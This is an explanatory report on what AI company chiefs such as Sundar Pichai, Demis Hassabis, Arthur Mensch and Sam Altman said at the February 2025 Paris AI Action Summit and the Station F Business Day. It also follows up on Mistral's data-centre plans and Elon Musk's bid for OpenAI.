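# What AI company chiefs said at the Paris AI Action Summit and the Station F Business Day, February 2025

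## The summit, the Business Day and who attended

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, co-chaired it. Politicians, executives, researchers and campaigners met at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The second day included an official Business Day at Station F, a startup campus in the east of the city. The heads of several leading AI companies attended, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Sundar Pichai of Google. The hosts were much keener to talk about investment than those of the two earlier summits had been.

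### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government began the series in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a small meeting about how to keep the most capable AI models from causing, or helping someone to cause, catastrophic harm. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to publish plans for handling severe risks. For the third summit, France replaced "safety" in the title with "action". In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli interprets "action" as "AI adoption" and says France wanted to convey optimism. India continued the series with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

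Safety was still on the agenda in Paris. In its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French Presidency listed trust in AI as one of five themes, alongside the future of work, innovation and culture, public interest AI and global governance, and promised to take stock of the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Axios' *Paris AI summit's high stakes* (2025) described an agenda that had widened to include climate, inequality and bias. Safety researchers were also active in Paris, mostly at side events. But the leaders on the main stage focused on other subjects. JD Vance, the US vice president, opened his speech by saying he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity". The political scientist Rob Reich, who quotes the line in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), saw a major shift from risk to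 "opportunity and national self-interest". Within days the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Two pieces of news from January strongly influenced the mood. One was Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres in the United States, which Donald Trump announced alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The other was DeepSeek, a Chinese startup whose cheap and capable model startled Silicon Valley. To a European government, Stargate suggested that nobody in Europe could afford to compete, while DeepSeek suggested that competing might cost less than everyone had assumed. Macron's office favoured the second conclusion. One of his officials called the summit a "wake-up call for France and Europe", according to Rojas (2025), in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*.

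French founders were already nervous in mid-January, shortly before the Stargate announcement. Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025) describes an anxious lunch at the Élysée Palace at that time. The guests included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, and Xavier Niel, the telecoms billionaire who founded Station F.

European regulation was also on people's minds, especially the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as in hiring or credit decisions. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under lighter disclosure rules, and most other software faces no specific requirements. A separate chapter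 covers general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral build. Their makers must document them and adopt a copyright policy, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, eight days before the summit opened, and the requirements for general-purpose models were then scheduled to take effect in August.

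In *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, Walt (2025) reports hearing from investors and executives at several events that EU rules, including the AI Act, can hold startups back, or at least make founders believe that their growth has limits. The claim about founders' beliefs is much easier to defend, because the AI Act had barely begun to apply. Vance told the summit that European regulation could kill the industry. Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to simplify the rules, though neither offered to give up the EU's commitments on privacy or climate.

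### Two days, two venues

The summit came at the end of an "AI Action Week". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, then a weekend of public events on AI and culture.

On Monday 10 February, the Grand Palais hosted a forum with talks, panels and demonstration stands. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, opened it, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford gave the keynote. Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), a guide that the French startup news site published that morning, listed Pichai and Mensch in the closing line-up with John Elkann, president of the carmaker Stellantis, and Patrick Pérez of the French research lab Kyutai. Macron spoke last. That evening he gave a dinner at the Élysée for visiting leaders and what the press kit calls "a few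 leading figures" in AI. The United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February* confirms that António Guterres attended the working dinner.

On Tuesday 11 February heads of state and government held a plenary session at the Grand Palais, which produced a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Business Day ran in parallel at Station F. According to La French Tech's *Are you ready for Business Day?*, it began at 9:00 with companies and public bodies whose AI projects the government had picked from more than 500 applications. Six round tables on industry, climate, cybersecurity, finance, healthcare and the workplace then ran until 17:00. The speakers came from firms such as ArcelorMittal, Crédit Agricole and AstraZeneca, which buy AI more than they build it. Macron came over from the Grand Palais to walk through the crowd. *French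 tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit* (Rose, 2025) describes executives packing the hall, hoping to speak to him.

### How many people, and how much money

Attendance counts for the Grand Palais differ. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* gives almost 1,000 attendees on the first day, while The News' *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* gives around 1,500 guests. CSIS reports more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries for the summit as a whole, compared with a cap of 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley Park. The French text of the declaration, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), also refers to more than 100 countries.

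Attendance at the Business Day is less certain. France Digitale, one of the organisers, promised over 2,000 participants on its page *Business Day* (2025), and Maddyness expected more than 6,000. Walt, writing two days after the event, put the crowd at about 4,000, which is the best of these figures because the other two are forecasts. *The Campus*, Yeddou's newsletter essay about Station F, gives the same figure for the number of people who pass through it on an average day.

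Macron had released the French investment total before the summit started. In a television interview on Sunday 9 February he announced €109 billion ($113 billion) of investment in AI in France "in the coming years", and he called this France's equivalent of Stargate. (Walt dates the announcement to Monday.) Most of the money was to come from private and foreign investors, not from the French state. Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), from the state agency that courts foreign investors, breaks the total down:

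- The United Arab Emirates would build a one-gigawatt AI campus for €50 billion. Maddyness gives a range of €30 billion to €50 billion for the same project.
- Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, would put €20 billion into data centres by 2030.
- Iliad, Niel's telecoms group, would invest more than €3 billion.
- Fluidstack, a British company, would build a very large AI computer with the French government, and Mistral would open a computing cluster south of Paris. The agency puts no price on either.

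The items with a stated price add up to between €53 billion and €73 billion, because estimates of the largest item differ by €20 billion. The list gives no sum for the rest, which is between a third and a half of the €109 billion. These were pledges, and France had reason to round up the total that week.

### Who ran the Business Day

Roxanne Varza directs Station F, which hosted much of the summit's business side, and was also one of the summit's five thematic envoys. She was responsible for innovation and culture, helped shape the summit's agenda on innovation, and coordinated a working group of governments, companies and other organisations in the months before the summit. Born in Palo Alto, she has led Station F since before it opened in 2017. She previously edited the French edition of the technology site TechCrunch and worked at Microsoft's startup incubator in Paris.

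In her preview, *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F*, Varza (2025) writes that Bletchley Park was about limiting the threat from AI, whereas Paris looks at the risks but "also seeks to highlight the opportunities". The preview lists Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Apple as partners of the campus. Several partners used their own spaces on the day for classes, pitches and demonstrations. The Business Day had a 17-page speaker list and required a separate invitation, even for people with tickets to the Grand Palais.

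Station F did not organise the day alone. The official press release, La French Tech's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), credits four organisers:

- Station F itself
- Bpifrance, the public investment bank
- France Digitale, an association of startups and investors
- Numeum, the trade body for French digital companies

According to the release, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and its startup office, the Mission French Tech, supported the Business Day. Varza and France Digitale describe the arrangement more loosely, and both count La French Tech among the partners that organized it. Either way, the state and the industry put the day on together. The evening party was more commercial. OpenAI, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and the French startup H Company hosted it with Station F, with support from the chipmaker AMD and the software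 company SAP.

### Which executives came

Advance lists of officials and executives are a poor guide to who attended. On 4 February, Rojas reported that China would send Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, but Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing came instead.

Maddyness reported that Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, had named Altman, Mensch and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in mid-January. Rojas added Pichai and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. By the opening morning, the Maddyness guide also listed Brad Smith of Microsoft and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. In early February, the Élysée was still talking about hosting Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and had not made clear whether Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had accepted an invitation. The guide lists neither man.

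The evidence of who attended varies a great deal. Malay Mail's *‘We have a mission’* (2025) contains an agency photograph of Altman and a report of his remarks at Station F. Several other sightings at the campus depend on a vivid but undated essay by Yeddou. The essay describes Yann LeCun as Meta's former chief AI scientist, so it was written well after the event, and it is unclear whether Yeddou was in the hall.

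Anthropic's *Paris Builder Summit* (2025) announced Amodei as a speaker at the company's own event on 11 February, and All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the AI Race* (2025), a rewrite of a TechCrunch report, says he gave an interview on stage there. His statement on the AI Action Summit, quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the AI Action Summit a ‘missed opportunity’*, begins "We were pleased to attend", which could mean that he attended himself or only that the company did.

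The best source on who attended from Microsoft is the company's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*. In it, Natasha Crampton, who oversees Microsoft's responsible AI work, writes that she led its delegation. She does not mention Smith.

| Executive | Role in February 2025 | Announced beforehand | Reported in Paris | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Yes | On stage at Station F, 11 February (Malay Mail, Yeddou); at Macron's closing session the same day (Walt) | Strong |
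| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | Yes | Speech at the Grand Palais, 10 February; at Macron's closing session, 11 February (Walt) | Strong |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Yes | Interview about his plans for his time in Paris, 10 February (Axios) | Fair: plans, not a sighting |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Yes | On stage at Anthropic's own event, 11 February (All Global News) | Good for Paris, thinner for the summit itself |
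| Arthur Mensch | Chief executive, Mistral | Yes | Behind Macron at Station F, 11 February (Yeddou); in the advance line-up for the Grand Palais, 10 February (Maddyness) | Fair |
| Clément Delangue | Chief executive, Hugging Face | Yes | Behind Macron at Station F, 11 February (Yeddou) | Fair: one later account |
| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder, Hugging Face | Not in the lists above | Spoke at Station F, 11 February (Walt) | Good |
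| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Not in the lists above | In Paris for the summit (Walt); on stage after Altman at Station F (Yeddou) | Good |
| Brad Smith | President, Microsoft | Yes | No sighting in these accounts | Doubtful |
| Natasha Crampton | Head of responsible AI, Microsoft | Not in the lists above | Led Microsoft's delegation (Microsoft) | Good: her own account |

Altman is the only head of a large American AI company these accounts mention at the Business Day. Amodei's event was the same Tuesday at the Espace Commines, a hall in the Marais. Its guests were French startups, and it was livestreamed from 9 a.m. Anthropic described the event as its first in Europe.

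## 10 February at the Grand Palais: Google, Mistral and Microsoft

Of these three companies, Google left the fullest record. Sundar Pichai spoke as the first day's sessions were ending, and Google published his prepared remarks that day under the title *The AI Action Summit* (2025). He may have changed some words on stage. The record for Mistral consists of interviews with Arthur Mensch and short quotations from him. For Microsoft, it is mainly an article that one of its executives wrote the following week.

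### Pichai's speech

Pichai called AI "the most profound shift of our lifetimes", bigger than the move to personal computers or to mobile phones. He started with his childhood in Chennai, where his family waited five years for a telephone. Until it came, he made a four-hour round trip to collect his mother's blood test results, and sometimes the hospital told him to come back the next day.

Pichai thought AI would reach people sooner than the telephone had reached his family, and his main evidence was its falling price. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers pay for them by the million. Pichai said a million tokens had cost $4 eighteen months earlier and now cost 13 cents. He called this a 97% fall, which is correct to the nearest percent. But he did not say which models he was comparing, and small models cost far less to run than large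 ones. He expected the price to keep falling but gave no figure or date, so nobody can check that forecast precisely.

Pichai spent much of the speech describing Google's work. His strongest example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize. Google made it free for scientists in 2021, and Pichai said more than 2.5 million researchers in over 190 countries were using it. He also gave Google's estimate that AlphaFold had saved hundreds of thousands of years of research, but didn't explain the calculation. He also said that Waymo's driverless cars had made more than four million passenger trips in 2024, and that Google's flood forecasts covered areas where 700 million people live. In Paris, Google was starting to work with the Institut Curie on predicting how patients with breast cancer would respond to treatment.

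Pichai then set out four conditions for spreading these benefits. The first was an "ecosystem of innovators" together with companies willing to adopt what they make. He cited Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness to argue that Europe's productivity depends on using new technologies.

The second was infrastructure. Pichai said the major technology companies had already committed $300 billion of capital spending for 2025, and Google expected to spend about $75 billion, a quarter of that. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, more than two and a half times the figure he gave in Paris, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026).

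The third condition was preparing workers. Pichai cited estimates that AI would soon assist people in a majority of European jobs and that 7% of jobs would face automation. He presented this as reassuring, and promised training for 20,000 people in 24 European countries. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, was more pessimistic at the Grand Palais the same day. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quotes her prepared remarks, in which she warned that AI would probably displace "many millions" of workers within five years. The European Union has roughly 200 million workers, so Pichai's 7% would be about 14 million, which is closer to Hoffman's figure than it sounds. The 20,000 training places are very few compared with that number.

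Pichai discussed risks under his fourth condition, that companies act boldly but responsibly. The risks he named were inaccurate answers, misuse such as deepfakes, effects on work, energy demand, and the digital divide becoming an "AI divide". He did not mention people losing control of advanced AI or using it to cause catastrophic harm, the dangers that had led to the series of summits. He also did not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the hosts had promised to take stock of them in Paris. The word "safety" occurs once in his prepared text, in a sentence about people escaping the Los Angeles wildfires.

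His advice to governments took the form of four tests. Good policy, he said:

- addresses risks without holding back innovation
- relies on existing laws and fills the gaps, instead of creating entirely new laws
- is consistent across countries
- promotes investment in infrastructure, people and adoption, including adoption by governments themselves

Pichai's second test was his most pointed remark to a European audience, because the AI Act, which he did not name, is an entirely new law.

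Near the end of his speech, Pichai delivered the line that the press picked up: "The biggest risk could be missing out." He argued that every generation worries about what new technology will do to the next, and that the worry almost always turns out to be wrong. He had learned mathematics with logarithmic tables and felt uneasy watching his children learn it with smartphones, and they "turned out just fine". This argument is weak because he had said earlier in the speech that AI is a bigger change than the computer or the phone. If so, we can't infer much about how children will fare with AI from how they fared with smartphones. The line also leaves out the possibility of adopting AI quickly while managing its risks badly.

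### Hassabis on DeepSeek and AGI

Demis Hassabis was in the hall, and Pichai asked the audience to applaud him, which is stronger evidence that he attended than the advance lists. Hassabis also spoke to journalists on 9 and 10 February, and most of what they reported was about DeepSeek, whose model had shaken technology shares in January.

On the Sunday, at an event Google hosted in Paris, Hassabis called DeepSeek's model "probably the best work" he had seen from China. NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China* also reports that he said the company had done very good engineering and changed things "on a geopolitical scale", but had used known techniques and made no new scientific advance.

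Hassabis was blunter in a Bloomberg interview at the summit the next day. DeepSeek had reported spending $5.6 million on the computing to train its model. He thought this covered only the final training run, "a fraction of the total cost" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He added that DeepSeek seemed to have trained its model on the outputs of Western models, a technique called distillation. He also said that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model, and that Google just didn't talk about it much.

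His point about the final training run is sensible, because a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff. His other claims are harder to assess. He gave no details of the distillation, and the report of the interview contains no figures for Gemini's efficiency. He also had an obvious interest in the matter, since Alphabet had announced its $75 billion plan the week before and investors were asking whether AI companies needed to spend so much.

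Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, also said on the Sunday that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "perhaps 5 years or something away", which points to about 2030. He defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have", and said society needed to prepare, both to share the benefits and to reduce the risks. Pichai's prepared speech the next day did not mention AGI.

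### Mensch and Mistral's customers

Shortly after Pichai's talk, Mensch told Ina Fried of Axios on stage, "We need Europeans, and we need the world, to actually adopt the technology faster." Both men were asking for more customers, but Mistral needed them more urgently. It had raised over $1 billion, far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek was giving away models that performed better than Mistral's.

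Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, a repost of a news report from the summit, quotes Mensch on how the company was changing. It had begun as "a science company" that made strong models for laptops, he said, and now built custom applications for businesses. Mistral and its partners used the week to publicise a series of deals:

- **Stellantis**, the carmaker, planned to replace the owner's manual in its mobile app with a Mistral assistant by the end of 2025. Mensch expected drivers eventually to control the vehicle itself by voice.
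- **Helsing**, a European defence company that works on strike drones and fighter-jet electronics, would develop "vision-language-action" models with Mistral. Such models take in images and instructions and produce actions for a machine to carry out. They would probably run on the equipment itself, without a link to a data centre.
- **France Travail**, the national employment agency, was using Mistral's technology to help jobseekers find openings.
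- **Veolia** was using it to help staff understand what was happening in its wastewater plants.
- **Orange**, the telecoms group, would do joint research with Mistral on networks for AI and sell two of its products to business customers.
- **Cisco**, the American maker of network equipment, extended an existing partnership.

The last two come from Börsen-Zeitung's *Mistral AI the superstar of the AI Action Summit in Paris*, which also lists a deal with Xavier Niel's Iliad. Neither account gives the value of any of these contracts.

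In his television interview on 9 February, Macron told viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Le Chat became the most downloaded iPhone app in France. But it ranked 66th in Germany and was outside the top 100 in Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to Kowatek, and several people at the summit doubted that other European countries would rely on a French supplier.

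Some of the doubts about revenue came from Nicolas Dufourcq, head of the public investment bank Bpifrance, an early shareholder in Mistral. "Everyone has to work with Mistral," he said, but he added that the company needed to bring in €500 million in 2025. Its 2024 revenue had been only tens of millions of euros, so this meant at least a fivefold increase in a year. He was much less worried about fundraising, and told Börsen-Zeitung that Mistral could raise €2 billion or €3 billion "by snapping their fingers".

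He was right about the fundraising. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025, and Mistral raised another €3 billion a year later. Revenue is harder to judge. By May 2026 Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue that year, VentureBeat (2026) reported from the company's conference, but that target does not show whether it reached Dufourcq's €500 million in 2025. Its customers had become more varied, with Airbus and BMW among them, and still included France Travail. Mistral had also renamed Le Chat as Vibe and shifted its emphasis to office work and programming.

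### What became of the data centre

Mensch made his largest promise on 9 February, the evening before the summit. Malay Mail's *French AI startup Mistral to invest several billion in first data centre* reports that he told the broadcaster TF1 that Mistral would invest "several billion euros" in its first data centre in France. He did not explain who would pay. The company wanted to control everything "from the computer to the software". He said the computing cluster would be in Essonne, a department south of Paris, and would let Mistral train more efficient systems "in just a few months' time".

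The details emerged over the following weeks. The site was at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris, and it belonged to someone else. DatacenterDynamics describes a four-hectare campus of modular data centres run by the French company Eclairion, which would host Mistral's training cluster. On 3 March 2025 Fluidstack (2025), a London cloud company, announced that it would build the cluster there with 18,000 chips. It promised delivery in 2025. The facility would draw 40 megawatts, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025). (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can use, because that limits how many chips they can run.)

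Mensch delivered the cluster after about a year, later than "a few months" suggested. According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first racks of Nvidia chips arrived in July 2025, began serving live users in February 2026 and took on outside customers in March. The timeline does not name the site, but it fits what Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, told the company's conference in May 2026. He said the 40-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel had been training models since early that year, VentureBeat reported.

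By then Fluidstack had left the Mistral project to concentrate on the United States, according to a March 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). It had also dropped a €10 billion, one-gigawatt data centre planned for Bosquel in northern France. This appears to be the very large AI computer that the French government had counted among the summit's investment pledges. The authorities reopened the Bosquel site to other bidders.

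In March 2026, seven banks lent Mistral $830 million to expand in Essonne with another 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, expected the equipment to be running in the second quarter of 2026, but there is little evidence that it was. Around June, Nvidia wrote that Mistral's first deployment was operating but that the company was still building a 44-megawatt centre at the site. In September, La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reported that Mistral had bought the 13,800 chips, but still referred to thousands of chips to be installed.

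It is also uncertain whether Mistral has spent "several billion euros" in Essonne. The only sum tied directly to the site is the $830 million loan. Mistral's €4 billion programme covers both France and Sweden. It includes a second, smaller Essonne site at Les Ulis, which Mistral planned to open in the third quarter of 2026 for running models rather than training them. The company has also reserved 96 megawatts at Fouju, south-east of Paris, for early 2028.

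Mistral's plans have since grown much faster than its construction. It now wants up to one gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030, about 25 times the original Essonne site. In August 2026 it began selling that capacity in advance as European Compute Units, which are described in Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Customers commit money now and receive computing power over several years as Mistral builds it. The first five organisations to sign up included ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, notes that the contracts last around five years with no early exit, and that almost none of the gigawatt exists. She also points out that ASML is one of Mistral's investors, which makes its order weaker evidence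 of demand than an order from an unconnected company.

Microsoft's order is bigger. In July 2026 it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing, according to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft is also an investor in Mistral, but this deal gave it no new stake. The arrangement is odd for Mistral, which set out to control the whole chain, because an American company will use part of the capacity and another, Nvidia, designs the chips. La Clé Publique defends it by arguing that technological independence means having enough alternatives to choose from, and doesn't require a country to make every component. On that view Mistral has gained some independence because it decides where the computing runs and who gets it, though it still can't expand without Nvidia.

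### Who represented Microsoft

The evidence is mixed on whether Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came to Paris. USISPF (2025), a business group that promotes US-India ties, lists him among those "in attendance" in its briefing on the summit but gives no event or remark for him. His name had been on advance lists, and the briefing's writer could easily have taken it from one of those.

However, Natasha Crampton said that she led the delegation. Smith, as the company's president, would be expected to lead it if he were there, although he could have come separately as a guest of the hosts. No known photograph, programme or quotation places him at the Grand Palais or Station F. He may have attended, but the only evidence is a single list, and no remarks by him at the summit are on record.

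Crampton did take part in the programme. A reader commenting on her article for Microsoft mentioned a session she held with Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics. Crampton doesn't mention the session in the article because she chose to write about what should happen next instead of reviewing the week. She was much more concerned with risk than Pichai had been.

Crampton's first priority was research. Just before the summit, independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the International AI Safety Report, a review of what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses. Crampton wanted more money for research to fill the gaps in evidence that the report had identified and to find better ways to reduce the risks. She also wanted government safety institutes to use the report's findings in their work, and companies to use them in internal rules such as Microsoft's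 Frontier Governance Framework. The scientists would then learn from the experience of both.

She also asked for simpler reporting across borders. The Hiroshima AI Process had just released a framework for companies to report voluntarily on how they follow its 11-point code of conduct for AI developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had all agreed to file reports in the first round. Microsoft would benefit because one common report is cheaper for a company that operates in many countries than a different one for each government. Outsiders could also compare the companies on the same points, though each company would be describing its own conduct.

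The third priority was free safety software. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub were backing ROOST, a nonprofit launched at the summit to give organisations of any size open-source tools for online safety. Crampton wrote that the startups she met in Paris were excited about it. Microsoft was also setting up a Responsible AI Future Foundation with the technology company G42 and the AI university MBZUAI, both from Abu Dhabi, to work on AI governance in the Middle East and the Global South.

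## 11 February: Sam Altman and the Business Day at Station F

Sam Altman gave his views on European regulation before he reached Paris, on a panel at Berlin's Technical University on Friday 7 February. Asked about the AI Act, he said OpenAI would "comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people", but warned of "economic impacts that will become societal impacts". Dawn's *Altman warns regulation may retard AI growth in Europe* (2025) also reports that he wanted to release products in Europe as quickly as in the rest of the world. However, OpenAI's video generator Sora, released in December, was still unavailable in the EU. Altman was more conciliatory than in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned law, then took it back within days.

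Altman made the economic argument again on 8 February in an article for the French newspaper Le Monde. For growth, jobs and progress, he wrote, "we must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop". The line appears in Business Day (2025), a South African newspaper unrelated to the Station F event. According to The Asia Business Daily, he also called AI central to an "existential challenge" for the EU, a phrase Mario Draghi had used in his report on competitiveness. He asked regulators to consider how their decisions would affect Europe's opportunities while others moved ahead.

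Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the Paris startup PRISM Eval, told Walt that Europeans were good at research, but that Europe had no company the size of OpenAI because they lacked "the capitalistic firepower".

OpenAI's corporate statement, also from 7 February, gave more space to safety. In it, OpenAI (2025) called the summit "another important milestone" towards responsible and beneficial AI. It listed French organisations that used its models, such as the drugmaker Sanofi, and promised an economic blueprint for Europe. It then described the Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for handling severe risks from its models. The framework covered four areas and rated the risk in each from low to critical:

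- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- models acting autonomously

OpenAI promised a revised framework later in the year and said it would draw on the Paris summit. In the revision, published in April 2025, it no longer tracked persuasion as one of the main risks. OpenAI also said in the statement that it had published safety reports on five systems since the Seoul summit, and that the American and British safety institutes had tested two of its models, o1-preview and o1. A longer companion document, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), repeated that the company would keep its promises from earlier summits. In the statement, OpenAI wrongly calls itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed, not companies. It did sign the Seoul commitments.

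### Vance's speech that morning

JD Vance's warning about "excessive regulation" came in a speech of about 15 minutes at the Grand Palais on Tuesday morning. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a full transcript, shows that he made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be the partner other countries chose.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
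- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

Vance then complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and about what it costs small firms to comply with the EU's privacy law. He said some foreign governments were thinking about "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He also warned against buying technology from authoritarian regimes, and his examples, surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, pointed to China. The Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI.

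Near the end of his speech, Vance said that his approach didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Earlier he had said that those demanding the strictest rules were very often companies that already led the market, and that governments should ask whether such rules would help the public or only those companies.

Vance's point that large companies can use regulation to keep out smaller ones could easily have applied to Altman, who in May 2023 had asked the US Congress to license the most powerful AI models. Vance was right that this can happen, but a rule that benefits a large company can also protect the public, so the company's motive does not show whether the danger is real.

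### Altman's interview with Clara Chappaz

Altman appeared at Station F later that day. Yeddou describes people standing on tiptoe with their phones raised while Altman waited beside the stage with Xavier Niel, Roxanne Varza and Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI. Altman wore the red rooster badge of La French Tech on his lapel. Chappaz then interviewed him in front of the crowd.

Altman praised France at length for "the engineering talent, the entrepreneurial spirit, the belief in energy". He expected energy to become "super important" as AI developed. That suited his hosts, because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and Macron had spent part of Monday promoting it to people who build data centres. Axios reported that Macron told them "Plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "Drill, baby, drill".

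Asked for advice to anyone trying to get into AI, Altman began by saying that Vance had "said a lot of things that I really liked" (Fox News, 2025). He singled out the scale of the economic opportunity, which Vance had compared to catching "lightning in a bottle". Altman said he had never seen a moment like it, though perhaps the start of the Industrial Revolution or the internet had been similar. Vance had made almost the same comparison that morning, with the steam engine and Bessemer steel. In the remarks Fox News quotes, Altman endorsed Vance's optimism and did not mention the vice president's attack on European rules.

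Fox News says only that Altman made these remarks at "the conference". A report by the news agency AFP, carried by Malay Mail, quotes the same words about a "moment that I've never seen before", followed by references to the Industrial Revolution and the internet in the same order. AFP places the remarks at a technology business event on the sidelines of the summit, and its photograph shows Altman at Station F. The two outlets were almost certainly quoting the same session, which would make it the interview that Yeddou describes.

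Altman advised founders that they could use AI in two ways. They could use it to run their companies better and do "way more with way less", for example with software engineering agents, which are AI systems that write and test code with little supervision. They could also build products that depended on AI from the start, as ChatGPT did. He thought people were too cautious in both cases because many were "still thinking about like last year's AI", which was much more limited.

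This was useful advice for a startup with little money, but it does not fit easily with Vance's assurance to workers. A company that does more with less may grow and hire, or it may employ fewer people, and Altman did not say which he expected.

### Musk's offer for OpenAI

Altman spent much of the day answering questions about Elon Musk. Late on Monday, the Wall Street Journal had reported that investors led by Musk were offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman refused within hours on X, formerly Twitter, and offered to buy the social network for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's bid and less than a quarter of the $44 billion Musk had paid for it in 2022. Clark and Metz (2025) reported the refusal that same evening in *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*.

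Altman and Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015. Musk left its board in 2018, later started a rival, xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its original purpose. By 2025 OpenAI consisted of a nonprofit and a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board oversaw both. Anyone who took over the nonprofit would therefore control the maker of ChatGPT.

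Musk's offer came at a difficult time because Altman was trying to restructure OpenAI. The company had promised to become a for-profit business before the end of 2026 or repay investors $6.6 billion, according to *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, in the French newsletter cafetech. Another funding round, of up to $40 billion, also depended on the change. The nonprofit would need fair compensation for giving up control, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to justify a lower figure, so the bid could cause OpenAI trouble even if it failed.

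Landi reported in *Sam Altman reiterates OpenAI ‘not for sale’ after Elon Musk-led bid* that, according to Musk's lawyer, Musk wanted to make OpenAI a nonprofit research lab again. This is hard to take at face value because Musk owns a competing AI company. It was also unclear how far the bid had got. Clarke (2025) called it a formal offer in *Has Elon Musk just put OpenAI in a tricky situation?*, but Larry Summers, an OpenAI board member, said on Tuesday that he had seen no formal communication about it, only media reports.

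Altman was polite about this at Station F. He said OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and "We are not for sale." Yeddou writes that between appearances he took calls from the United States in the campus's glass phone booths.

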